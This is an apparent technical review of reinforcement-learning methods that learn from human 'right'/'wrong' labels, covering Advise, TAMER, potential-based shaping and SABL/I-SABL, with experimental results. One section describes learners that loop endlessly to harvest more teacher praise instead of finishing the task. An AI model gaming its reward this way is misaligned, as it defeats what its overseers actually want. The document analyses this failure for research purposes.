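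With Bayesian Q-learning, the learner's confidence in the points also keeps growing, so the outcome depends on whether that confidence or the balances grow faster. If the teacher stops giving labels once the learner behaves well, as Cobot's most enthusiastic users did, the balances stop changing and the points can outweigh them again.

None of this has much to do with whether the agent *should* follow the teacher or the points when they conflict. The product rule is for combining two sources of evidence about one fact, which move is right. Here, what the teacher wants and what scores best are different facts, and no value of C determines which should guide the agent. A designer who wrote the points as a rough stand-in for the teacher's wishes would want the agent to follow the labels, while one who cares about the score and treats the teacher as a helpful but fallible guide would want it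 to follow the points. The 2013 experiments don't test such a conflict, because the simulated teacher's labels came from the optimal actions and the penalty for tied moves kept the labels and points in agreement.

### States that never come up twice

Advise stores the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for every move in every state. This table is practical for a board with 10,000 states, but it grows quickly with the size of the game. When Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger from a four-by-four grid with two cars to a six-by-six grid with four cars, their simulated teacher had 33,360 states to label.

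The table fails in a continuous state space, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot arm. The arm almost never repeats a state exactly, so nearly every state it enters has no labels and the formula returns the prior, however many moves the teacher has labeled. The learner needs a way to apply each label to similar states as well.

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, use a neural network for this. Their algorithm, Deep Policy Shaping, feeds the state into the network, which returns a number y between 0 and 1 for each action, the estimated probability that the action is right. Several actions can be right in the same state. The designers treat an action's true rightness as a hidden variable that the learner never observes, and each label as a report on it that is correct with probability C:

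probability of a "right" label = y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C)

probability of a "wrong" label = y × (1 − C) + (1 − y) × C

Training adjusts the network to make the labels more probable, by reducing the negative logarithm of these expressions. Because the expressions allow for error, a mistaken label can do only limited damage. If a network assigns zero probability to an action being right and the teacher labels it right, the penalty would be unlimited if every label were treated as correct. With C = 0.8, the penalty is never more than 1.61, because the expressions allow a 20% chance that the label is mistaken.

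*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account by Wei and colleagues, reports that their method matches the original in a game with discrete states. It uses the same model of how labels arise, but training doesn't produce the same probabilities. After one "right" label at C = 0.8, Advise gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, whereas the network's penalty keeps falling until y reaches 1. After twelve "right" and ten "wrong" labels, Advise gives 0.94, while the penalty is lowest at about 0.58. The results differ because Advise calculates the probability that a single fixed fact, the action being right, lies behind all 22 labels, while the penalty is calculated as if rightness were drawn again for each label and y were how often the action is right.

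The network can therefore become overconfident after a handful of labels. To guard against this, Wei and colleagues give it several sets of outputs on a shared base, since disagreement among the sets is a sign of uncertainty. They also restrict the outputs to a band around one half that narrows as training goes on. The learner then multiplies the outputs by its own policy, as in Advise, but the labels gradually lose their influence.

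The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a target. The simulated teacher, a network trained in advance, gave a label every ten steps for the first 10,000 steps and then stopped. It labeled an action right if the action's Q-value was within 2.5% of the best available, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. The table compares Deep Policy Shaping with the same learner without labels, a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of storing them individually. The measure is the area under the learning curve, which plots the average cumulative reward at each time step.

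| Correct labels | Average of 100 random settings | Best of ten settings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +35% |
| 75% | +4% (not significant) | +15% |
| 60% | −2% (not significant) | +6% (not significant) |

The averages are the fairer comparison, because the learner without labels had no settings to pick from and because nobody can try ten settings on a human teacher. By the averages, only error-free labels clearly helped. The researchers also told the algorithm the true value of C and flipped labels with the same probability in every state, as the model assumes. They used no human teachers and left the effect of a wrong value of C to later work.

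The network depends on people labeling similar states alike, which they may not do. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) plots feedback from 50 human evaluators on three games, and the feedback often differs sharply between moments in the same run that look almost identical. A network trained on such feedback would treat the differences as error, even if the evaluator had a reason for them that the state doesn't show.

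Language offers another way to carry advice to new states. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, trained a network to link descriptions of moves in Frogger to the squares next to the frog, so that the advice would still apply on a different map. They multiplied the network's policy by the learner's own, and report that the advised learner learned faster on unfamiliar maps than one without advice. Their descriptions came from simulated teachers too. They also made the advice fade during training, so that the learner could disregard advice that led to low Q-values. If the advice and the points keep disagreeing, the learner therefore ends up following the points, as it does with the narrowing band in Deep Policy Shaping.

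### Later versions

Multiplying policies has proved useful for more than learning from labels. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) multiplies a learner's policy by any outside policy, such as a hand-written rule of thumb or a backup controller.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes the closest recent descendant of Advise. Its learner takes labels from several simulated teachers and estimates each teacher's consistency as it learns. After each game, it combines the labels with its experience, using the full product rule with an even prior, and requests labels on those of its moves whose rightness is most uncertain.

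Erskine and colleagues measured how fast the learner improved by the area under its learning curve, which is larger when learning is faster. On the small Pac-Man board, the area was 547 without labels, 632 with labels on randomly chosen moves and 661 with labels on uncertain ones. In a taxi game, the choice of which moves to label made almost no difference (209 against 210). They suggest that when many routes lead to success, a learner may not know which of several good moves is best, but doesn't need to. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the target range 61% of the time without labels, 80% with labels on random moves and 89% with labels on uncertain ones.

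The learner decides which moves are uncertain by assuming that its uncertainty about a Q-value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. This can make it overconfident in much the same way as Bayesian Q-learning. At the learning rate of 0.05 that Erskine and colleagues used, twenty wins from moving up in the last-pellet state would bring the estimate to about 327, still far from the true 509, but would cut the learner's estimated uncertainty by more than three quarters. The method also still relies on a table, which they acknowledge won't scale to larger problems.

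Other recent work uses the noisy binary label but not the product. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains programs to operate a computer, using an automated judge that looks at the screen and decides whether the program has completed its task. The method allows for the judge's mistakes, but it treats each verdict as a noisy reward rather than as a report on which action was right.

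## Reading a label as a reward

Before Advise, most researchers treated a label as a reward. "Right" becomes +r, "wrong" becomes −r, and the learner tries to maximize its reward. This requires no model of the teacher, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can use the numbers directly. The learner can either predict the next label and choose the action with the best prediction, or add up all the labels it expects to receive, as Q-learning does with rewards. Predicting the next label has worked well with human teachers, but adding up future labels can fail badly.

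### Predicting the next label

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced the best-known method of the first kind, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They start from the observation that a teacher who labels a move has already considered its long-term effects, so the learner doesn't have to work these out for itself. It only has to learn H(s, a), the label that the teacher would give to action a in state s. With a table of estimates, the update after a label h is

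new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + α × [ h − old H(s, a) ]

This is the Q-learning update without the term for later rewards. The learner then takes the move for which H is highest. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features instead of a table, so a label also affects the predictions for similar states.

TAMER needs no game score, and it learned quickly from real people. Nine people taught it Tetris, and by the third game their learners cleared about 66 lines per game. An algorithm that learned from the score alone cleared about 5 at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other algorithms eventually did far better than TAMER, and one cleared more than 500,000 lines, but they needed thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to high-dimensional states such as screen images, and its learners outplayed their own teachers at an Atari game.

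Treating labels as numbers also lets the teacher make feedback stronger or weaker. In a later study by Knox and Stone, participants had one key for reward and one for punishment, and could press faster to make the feedback stronger. A teacher could punish a detour mildly and a collision severely, which helps a learner that must choose between two bad moves. Advise cannot represent this difference in strength, and would count three quick presses of the reward key as three independent reports that the move was intended.

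TAMER also handles late labels well. Knox and Stone tested it on Mountain Car, a game where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions. Knox and Stone assumed that each label was about a single moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. Each action then got a share of the credit equal to the probability that the label was about it.

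If a label arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because the teacher can't have reacted to it yet. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The learner compares the label with the weighted average of its predictions for these actions, then divides the correction among them in the same proportions. With 19 human teachers, TAMER beat a standard algorithm on average for the first five attempts, and then the two performed about equally well.

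A version of Advise could use the same shares, and Griffith and colleagues suggest Knox and Stone's approach as a starting point. If a label has a 37.5% chance of being about a given move, and is otherwise as likely to be "right" as "wrong", then at C = 0.8 it is correct about that move 61% of the time. It therefore changes the log-odds by 0.46 instead of 1.39.

TAMER also adapts more easily than Advise when the teacher's standards rise. Suppose a teacher praises a move 30 times and then starts to call it wrong. With a learning rate of 0.2, four "wrong" labels turn TAMER's prediction negative, whereas Advise needs 30 to bring the label balance back to zero. But a few mistaken labels in a row can also overturn a long record. TAMER also doesn't track how many labels its prediction is based on. For an intended move and a teacher with C = 0.8, the prediction hovers around +0.6 whether the learner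 has received a hundred labels or a thousand.

### When circling pays better than finishing

A learner that adds up future labels can find that it earns more by never finishing the task. Suppose Pac-Man is just below the last pellet, there are no points, and γ is 0.9. The teacher says "right" (+1) to every step towards the pellet and says nothing about steps away from it. Eating the pellet earns 1 and ends the game. Stepping down and back up again, over and over, earns

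0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0 + 0.9³ × 1 + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.7

The learner therefore earns the most reward by shuttling up and down. For eating the pellet to earn more than shuttling, the teacher would have to label at least 71% of the backward steps as wrong.

Even a teacher who labels every move correctly can cause this. Imagine a corridor of three squares leading to an exit, with a trapdoor on the third square that drops the learner back to the first. The teacher labels each step forward "right" and the trapdoor "wrong". Leaving by the exit earns 1. Taking the trapdoor loses 1, but the learner then collects two more "right" labels on its way back to the third square, and repeating this circuit forever is worth about 2.6 after discounting. Each label is correct for its own move, and the problem comes only from adding the labels up.

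Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem and show that human teachers readily cause it. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris learners cleared fewer than 10 lines a game, but their teachers still rewarded them more than they punished them.

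Knox and Stone then trained new learners to maximise the total of the labels predicted for the 19 Mountain Car teachers. With γ at 1, so that later labels counted in full, all 19 learners ended up with the worst possible score. The five they watched were all going round in circles. However, these teachers had been training a learner that chose actions using only the next label, so they might have labelled differently if they had seen the circling.

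To test this, the researchers had people teach a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, using one of five values of γ from 0 to 1. The teachers did adapt, and with γ at 0.99 or above, most punished more than they rewarded. One teacher whose learner had γ at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. But learners with a high γ still reached the goal less often. Of the 42 teachers, 35 gave labels that added up to a net reward around some circuit, including half of those who mostly punished.

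Setting γ to 0, as TAMER does, removes the problem because the learner no longer adds up future rewards. Earlier designers had already lowered γ, to 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie, whereas learners with programmed rewards rarely use values below 0.9. Another remedy is to send the learner back to the start when it reaches the goal, so that it can keep receiving praise after finishing. With this change, people successfully trained learners on the same grid with γ at 0.99.

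These far-sighted learners had an advantage over TAMER because they seemed to have learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained learners with γ at 0.99 found another way, while none with γ below 0.9 did. However, these learners knew the map and could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move. When the researchers switched to a method that mostly updated nearby squares, as a learner in a larger world would have to, performance fell sharply.

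An agent can't earn extra reward by going in circles if the reward comes only once, at the end of the task. Rewards from the automated judge for computer-use agents work this way, as do 0/1 rewards for a language model's finished answers.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

If the game has points, a designer can add extra rewards without making circling profitable, provided that the extra rewards take a particular form. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the learner receives an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

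F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best, and that no other form guarantees this for every task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition when γ is 1, which is that the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero. Differences in potential always do, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed and descended by the same amount.

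A teacher's labels don't usually add up this way. If the potential is minus the number of steps to the pellet and γ is 1, every step towards the pellet gets a reward of 1 and every step away gets −1, so a teacher who praises steps towards the pellet but ignores steps away breaks the rule. In the corridor, the trapdoor undoes two steps of progress and should get −2, but a "wrong" is worth only −1. Changing r doesn't fix this, because r scales both kinds of label equally.

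Potential-based rewards also can't teach the learner to prefer anything that the points don't already favour. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with different Q-values and gets no extra rewards. The potential therefore only changes where the learner starts. This helps if the labels are hints about how to score well, but not if the teacher wants something that the points leave out.

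Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues show how to convert any extra reward into potential-based form in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their learner trains a second table of values on the negative of the extra reward and uses the table's entries as potentials as they change. Once the table has settled, the converted reward equals the original extra reward on average.

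They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, and rewarded every step right or down. When they added this reward directly, the learner found a loop and got worse with practice. With the converted version, it learned faster than it did without any extra reward. They also show that loops aren't always harmful. Adding the reward directly did much less damage in a pole-balancing task, because the aim there is to keep the pole up for as long as possible.

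### Changing the choice of move instead of the score

Another way to combine labels with points is to leave the points alone and let the labels affect only which move the learner picks. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of combining a trained TAMER model with points. According to Griffith and colleagues, two methods that change only the choice of move, *Action Biasing* and *Control Sharing*, consistently did best in Knox and Stone's experiments. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with these two and with *reward shaping*, which adds the labels to the points:

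| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learn from R(s, a) + B × H instead of the points R(s, a) |
| Action Biasing | Take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B × H |
| Control Sharing | With probability B (at most 1), take the action with the highest H; otherwise choose as usual |

Here H is the feedback stored for an action in a state, with each "right" worth +r and each "wrong" worth −r. B, the influence of that feedback, rises by b when the teacher labels the action in that state and falls by d at every other step. A designer has to choose r, b and d, although r doesn't affect Control Sharing, which depends only on which action has the highest H.

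Griffith and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and, for Action Biasing, r to 100, b to 1 and d to 0.001. With this γ, going up in the last-pellet state is worth only about 12 points more than going left. A single label that wrongly marks left as correct adds 100 points to left, so if no other labels arrive, the agent prefers left for nearly 900 steps.

Action Biasing is closely related to Advise, which also adds a number to each Q-value when it uses Boltzmann choice. This partly supports the NIPS reviewer who thought the label balance looked like a value. Griffith and colleagues had answered that they keep the balance separate from the learner's utilities, but Action Biasing also keeps its feedback separate. Their answer to another reviewer, who thought the theoretical advance was small, is more persuasive. They agreed that Advise is closest in principle to Action Biasing, but said their main innovation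 was interpreting labels as probabilities, so that nobody has to decide how many points a label is worth.

### The 2013 comparison

Griffith and colleagues compared the four methods on the five-by-five Pac-Man board and a four-by-four Frogger grid with two cars and two water hazards. Crossing the road in Frogger earned 500 points, while being run over or jumping into the water lost 500. Each learner used Bayesian Q-learning and played 300 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 runs.

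The simulated teacher labelled each move with probability L, and each label was correct with probability C. The researchers tuned r with every move labelled correctly, choosing from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and kept the chosen values for the harder settings. They gave Advise the true value of C, except in a separate test where they gave it a wrong one.

In the table, 0 means that the labels brought no improvement over Bayesian Q-learning alone, and 1 would be the best possible result.

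| Game | L | C | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Frogger | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Pac-Man | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Frogger | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pac-Man | 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| Frogger | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
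| Pac-Man | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Frogger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The headings in the 2013 paper appear to swap the values of L and C for the two middle settings. The rows here follow its text, which puts the −2.87 under reduced consistency.)

Advise did best in six of the eight cases, and its clearest advantage was that poor labels did it almost no harm. At C = 0.55, where labels are barely better than chance, it gave the labels little weight and so performed about as well as a learner without them. Control Sharing did very badly in Pac-Man at that setting, because each new label raises B to at least 1, and the labels then completely determine the learner's action.

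Action Biasing beat Advise in Pac-Man, 0.25 to 0.13, when the teacher labelled half the moves with 80% accuracy. Griffith and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels being frequent enough that relying on them too heavily, as Action Biasing does, did no damage and gave the learner an extra push towards the goal. Action Biasing also led in Frogger at C = 0.55, but by less than the standard deviation of either result.

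Loops partly explain the scores for reward shaping. When labels are scarce, the learner may have a "right" label for stepping forward and no label for stepping back, as in the pellet example. Griffith and colleagues report that the learner could get stuck in endless loops in Frogger whenever r was above 1, so they had to use r = 1 there. In Pac-Man they could use r = 100, because Pac-Man moved back and forth between two squares only until the ghost came close.

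Since the researchers had tuned the rival methods only for perfect labels, they also tried other reward sizes for Action Biasing. With moderately good labels (L = 0.5, C = 0.8), reward sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000 could all produce good results. At C = 0.55 in Pac-Man, a reward size of 1,000 made the learner much worse than one without labels, and the best size was 0, which ignores the teacher. The right reward size therefore depends on how accurate the teacher is, and Advise adjusts for this through C. The researchers didn't retune b and d for the harder settings, so the rival methods might have done better with retuning than the table suggests.

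The other three methods showed a different weakness in the larger version of Frogger, which has 33,360 states. The simulated teacher based its labels on the best actions that Bayesian Q-learning had found, with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. Over 50,000 games, averaged across 160 runs, these three methods made almost no difference, while Advise still learned faster than a learner without labels. Advise keeps its label balances indefinitely, but in the other methods, at their original settings, a single label's influence disappears after 1,000 steps. In a game this size, the learner will often not have returned to the same state by then. A slower decay might fix this, but someone would have to find the right rate for each game.

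All these results come from a teacher that behaves exactly as Advise assumes, with independent errors, a constant C and no delay. Such a teacher is useful for testing an algorithm because researchers can change one property of the labels at a time, an advantage that one of the NIPS reviewers praised. The experiments show that if labels are noisy verdicts, Advise uses them well and doesn't need retuning when the game gets larger.

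They can't show that people label this way, and they leave out the strong praise and late labels that TAMER can handle. The comparison didn't include TAMER, and the evidence for TAMER comes from human teachers. Griffith and colleagues never tested labels on fewer than 10% of moves, although Cobot's users labelled only about 5% of its actions and the same reviewer wanted to see results below 1%. A later user study compared methods that use labels as numbers against a probabilistic model of labels, but that model also used the teacher's silence as evidence.

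## Reading silence as well as labels

Advise learns nothing from a move that the teacher doesn't label, because it assumes that teachers are equally likely to stay silent after a good move and a bad one. Many teachers are more likely to stay silent after one than the other. If a dog trainer gives treats for good behaviour and never scolds, getting no treat suggests to the dog that it did something wrong, while silence from a trainer who only scolds suggests that it behaved well.

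Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, treat a label as a message that the teacher chooses whether to send. What silence means then depends on the teacher's habits, which they sort into four training strategies:

| Strategy | After a correct move | After an incorrect move | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually "right" | Usually "wrong" | Little |
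| Reward-focused | Usually "right" | Usually silence | The move was wrong |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually "wrong" | The move was right |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | Little |

### Three possible responses

In their model, the teacher responds to a move in two steps. The teacher first judges whether it was the intended move, and gets this wrong with probability ε. Then the teacher decides whether to speak. A teacher who thinks the move was correct stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise answers "right". One who thinks it was incorrect stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise answers "wrong". This gives three possible responses:

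| Response | Probability if the move is intended | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| "Wrong" | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

Silence has two terms in each column because the teacher may have judged the move either way before deciding to say nothing.

The labels provide the same evidence as in Advise. For a "right", the factor 1 − μ+ appears in both columns and cancels, leaving odds of (1 − ε) to ε in favour of the move. These are the Advise odds, C ÷ (1 − C), with C = 1 − ε. A "wrong" gives the same odds against the move. Praise is therefore equally strong evidence whether the teacher rarely speaks or comments on everything.

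This also means that "right" and "wrong" always have equal weight, so the model, like Advise, doesn't fit a teacher who praises too generously. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) used a version of Advise with separate probabilities for good and bad moves. A "right" multiplied the odds by 3.5, while a "wrong" only halved them.

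Silence is evidence whenever μ+ and μ− differ. Take a reward-focused teacher with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9:

probability of silence if the move is intended = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

probability of silence if it is not = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

If the learner initially gives the move a 0.50 chance of being intended, one silence lowers this to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.82) = 0.18. A "wrong" from the same teacher would lower it to 0.10. Silence lowers the log-odds by 1.52 and "wrong" lowers them by 2.20, so this teacher's silence is about 70% as strong as an explicit "wrong". With a punishment-focused teacher, whose two silence rates are swapped, the same silence raises the probability to 0.82. If the rates are equal, silence leaves it at 0.50, as in Advise.

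For a given ε, the effect of a silence depends only on the ratio of μ+ to μ−. A teacher with μ+ = 0.05 and μ− = 0.45 labels most moves of both kinds and so counts as balanced. This teacher is silent less often, but one silence still moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.18.

### SABL and a teacher with known habits

Loftin and colleagues built this model into an algorithm called Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL). SABL needs values for ε, μ+ and μ− before training starts. Like the softmax form of Advise, it assumes one intended move in each state and begins with equal probabilities. After each response, it multiplies every candidate's probability by the matching entry in the table above and divides by the total. It then takes the most probable move, whereas Advise chooses in proportion to the probabilities. If the teacher gives several labels for one move, SABL uses only the last, so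 a teacher who presses the wrong key can correct the mistake straight away.

If the learner goes left in the last-pellet state and the reward-focused teacher says nothing, the probability that left is correct falls from 0.25 to 0.07. The probability for each of the other three moves rises to 0.31, so the learner will try one of them next. If the teacher were equally likely to stay silent after correct and incorrect moves, all four probabilities would stay at 0.25.

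### I-SABL and a teacher with unknown habits

A learner usually won't know how often its teacher stays silent after correct and incorrect moves. If labels have already settled the intended move in some states, the learner can estimate these rates by counting silences after each kind of move there, then use them to interpret silence in other states. But estimating the rates requires knowing which moves were correct, and the learner relies partly on the rates to work that out.

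Inferring-SABL, or I-SABL, handles this with *expectation–maximisation*, a standard method for estimating something when another unknown quantity stands in the way. The algorithm alternates between the two problems:

1. Start with a random guess at the intended policy.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and calculate how probable the teacher's whole record of responses would be under every pair of silence rates between 0 and 1. Since all pairs start out equally likely, these probabilities, scaled to a total of one, give each pair's weight.
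3. In each state, choose the move that best explains the responses there, averaging the log-probability of the responses over the weighted pairs.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the policy stops changing.

Step 3 reduces to a simple rule. Let n+(a), n−(a) and n0(a) be the numbers of "right" labels, "wrong" labels and silences that followed move a in the state. Supposing that a is the intended move, instead of supposing that it isn't, multiplies the probability of each "right" by (1 − ε)/ε and the probability of each "wrong" by ε/(1 − ε). It multiplies the probability of each silence by the ratio of the two entries in the bottom row of the table. After taking logarithms and dropping the terms that are the same for every move, the learner picks the move with the highest value of

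score(a) = ln( (1 − ε) ÷ ε ) × [ n+(a) − n−(a) ] + b × n0(a)

where b is the weighted average of

ln( [ (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− ] ÷ [ εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− ] )

Loftin and colleagues write the rule as α(n+ − n−) + βn0, where α and β are the two coefficients above multiplied by the same positive number. This scaling doesn't change the choice of move.

The square bracket in the score is the label balance from Advise. I-SABL adds one term to it, the number of silences multiplied by a weight it learns from the teacher's record. The weight is negative for a reward-focused teacher and positive for a punishment-focused one. If ε is 0.1 and I-SABL's estimates of the silence rates have converged to 0.1 and 0.9, each label counts for 2.20 and each silence for −1.52. Three silences then count slightly more against a move than two "wrong" labels.

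The method needs some explicit labels. If the teacher never gives any, the record fits silence meaning a good move just as well as silence meaning a bad one. If the method randomly guesses that the silent moves were right, it estimates a positive b, which reinforces the guess. The same happens in reverse if it guesses that they were wrong.

Loftin and colleagues used simulated teachers on a 15-by-15 grid to measure how much assuming the wrong strategy slows learning. The learner had to identify which of 192 policies the teacher intended, each the best for a particular goal and set of obstacles to avoid. The simulated teachers misjudged 5% of moves and had silence rates of 0.1 or 0.9. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner settled on the intended policy.

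| Teacher's strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time when the teacher was reward-focused or punishment-focused. Interpreting silence as the opposite of what the teacher meant was much worse, because a learner that treats a reward-focused teacher's silence as approval becomes more confident in most of its mistakes. I-SABL learned almost as fast as the version of SABL that was given the teacher's strategy, except with the punishment-focused teacher, where it took about 50% longer.

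I-SABL also needed only 15 explicit labels from the punishment-focused teacher, against 54 from the reward-focused one. A teacher who comments only on mistakes comments less often as the learner improves, and I-SABL treats the silence as confirmation. These simulated teachers followed the model exactly, so the results don't show whether people's silence fits it as closely.

### How people used silence

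Loftin and colleagues ran two online studies with volunteers from a university game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online dog-training communities. Each participant trained a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The dog's move had no effect on where the next rat appeared. The learner had no information about which points were on the same side, so it had to learn the 12 cases separately. Participants ended a session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would.

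The researchers classified a session as balanced if the participant labelled more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the incorrect ones. They classified it as reward-focused if the participant labelled more than half of the correct moves but not of the incorrect ones, and punishment-focused if the reverse was true. They later repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The right-hand column combines three of the Mechanical Turk experiments and leaves out sessions where the learner got fewer than half the cases right.

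| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The two groups differed in several ways that could explain the gap. Many of the volunteers were dog trainers. In the study with the more varied participants, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to comment on as many moves as possible. In both groups, teachers who mostly praised far outnumbered teachers who mostly punished.

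The researchers also expected people to be reluctant to punish an animal, so some workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. The strategies didn't differ significantly between the dog and the robot or between the snake and the arrow. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 8% to 15% in the experiments without the cry. This difference wasn't significant in their tests either, though Loftin and colleagues conclude that conditions like the cry influenced people's strategies.

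In the study with the more varied volunteers, participants changed strategy between the first and second halves of 15% of sessions, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, and started punishing them once the dog had learned what to do.

The meaning of such a teacher's silence changes during training, and neither algorithm models this. Suppose a reward-focused teacher praises a move ten times and then stops because the dog obviously knows it. With a fixed silence weight of −1.52, the next 15 silences would cancel the evidence from all ten praises. This affects I-SABL less than SABL, because silence after moves it already estimates to be correct raises its estimate of μ+, which weakens the evidence from further silences. However, I-SABL still fits one pair of silence rates to the whole session.

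Loftin and colleagues could also estimate how often people's labels were mistaken, because the correct move is always known here. The average error rate was 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for the Mechanical Turk workers who trained the dog or the robot. These rates correspond to a consistency of about 0.92 and 0.97, well above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed for Pac-Man.

Much of this is probably due to the task. Anyone can see which side a rat is coming from, so there was little room for bad judgement, and the participants who explained their mistakes mentioned hitting the wrong button and mistiming their responses. Applying either figure to a task in which the teacher may not know the right move would be risky.

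The estimates could also be too low. The researchers could count only explicit labels, since silence can't be classed as correct or mistaken. When a reward-focused teacher misjudges a correct move, it usually stays silent, so the error isn't recorded. Suppose such a teacher has a true error rate of 0.1 and stays silent after 10% of the moves it judges right and 90% of those it judges wrong. If the learner already makes the right move 90% of the time, only about 2.4% of the teacher's labels would be mistaken.

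### Whether reading silence helped

One of the volunteer studies, with 126 users, compared SABL with two numeric learners, which counted labels as +1 or −1 and chose the move with the highest average. One numeric learner ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. SABL learned all 12 cases correctly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as zero.

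The researchers gave SABL equal silence rates in that study, so it ignored silence too, and this large difference is not evidence for reading silence. Its advantage must have come from how it handled labels. SABL used only the last label for each move, while the numeric learners added up every press of the key, so participants training them had to outweigh an early mistake instead of just correcting it. Averages can also hide repeated evidence. If a teacher has called all four moves "wrong" once, including the correct one by mistake, every average is −1. Another "wrong" for a bad move leaves its average at −1 but lowers its label balance to −2, which makes SABL try something else.

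The other volunteer study, with 43 users, does test the value of silence. It compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned all 12 cases in 50% of sessions, against 23% for SABL, and took significantly fewer moves to do so. The two reached 50% and 75% accuracy about equally fast, which makes sense if I-SABL has to learn some cases from labels before it can interpret silence in the rest.

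The participants in this study were well suited to I-SABL. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) reports recruiting them only through dog-training forums. The 2015 account lists the same recruitment sources for both studies, but also notes that only four participants in this study had no dog-training experience. About three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy. The Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly used balanced strategies, also trained both algorithms, but Loftin and colleagues compare performance only for the volunteers. The evidence that I-SABL does no harm with teachers who label nearly everything comes from simulations.

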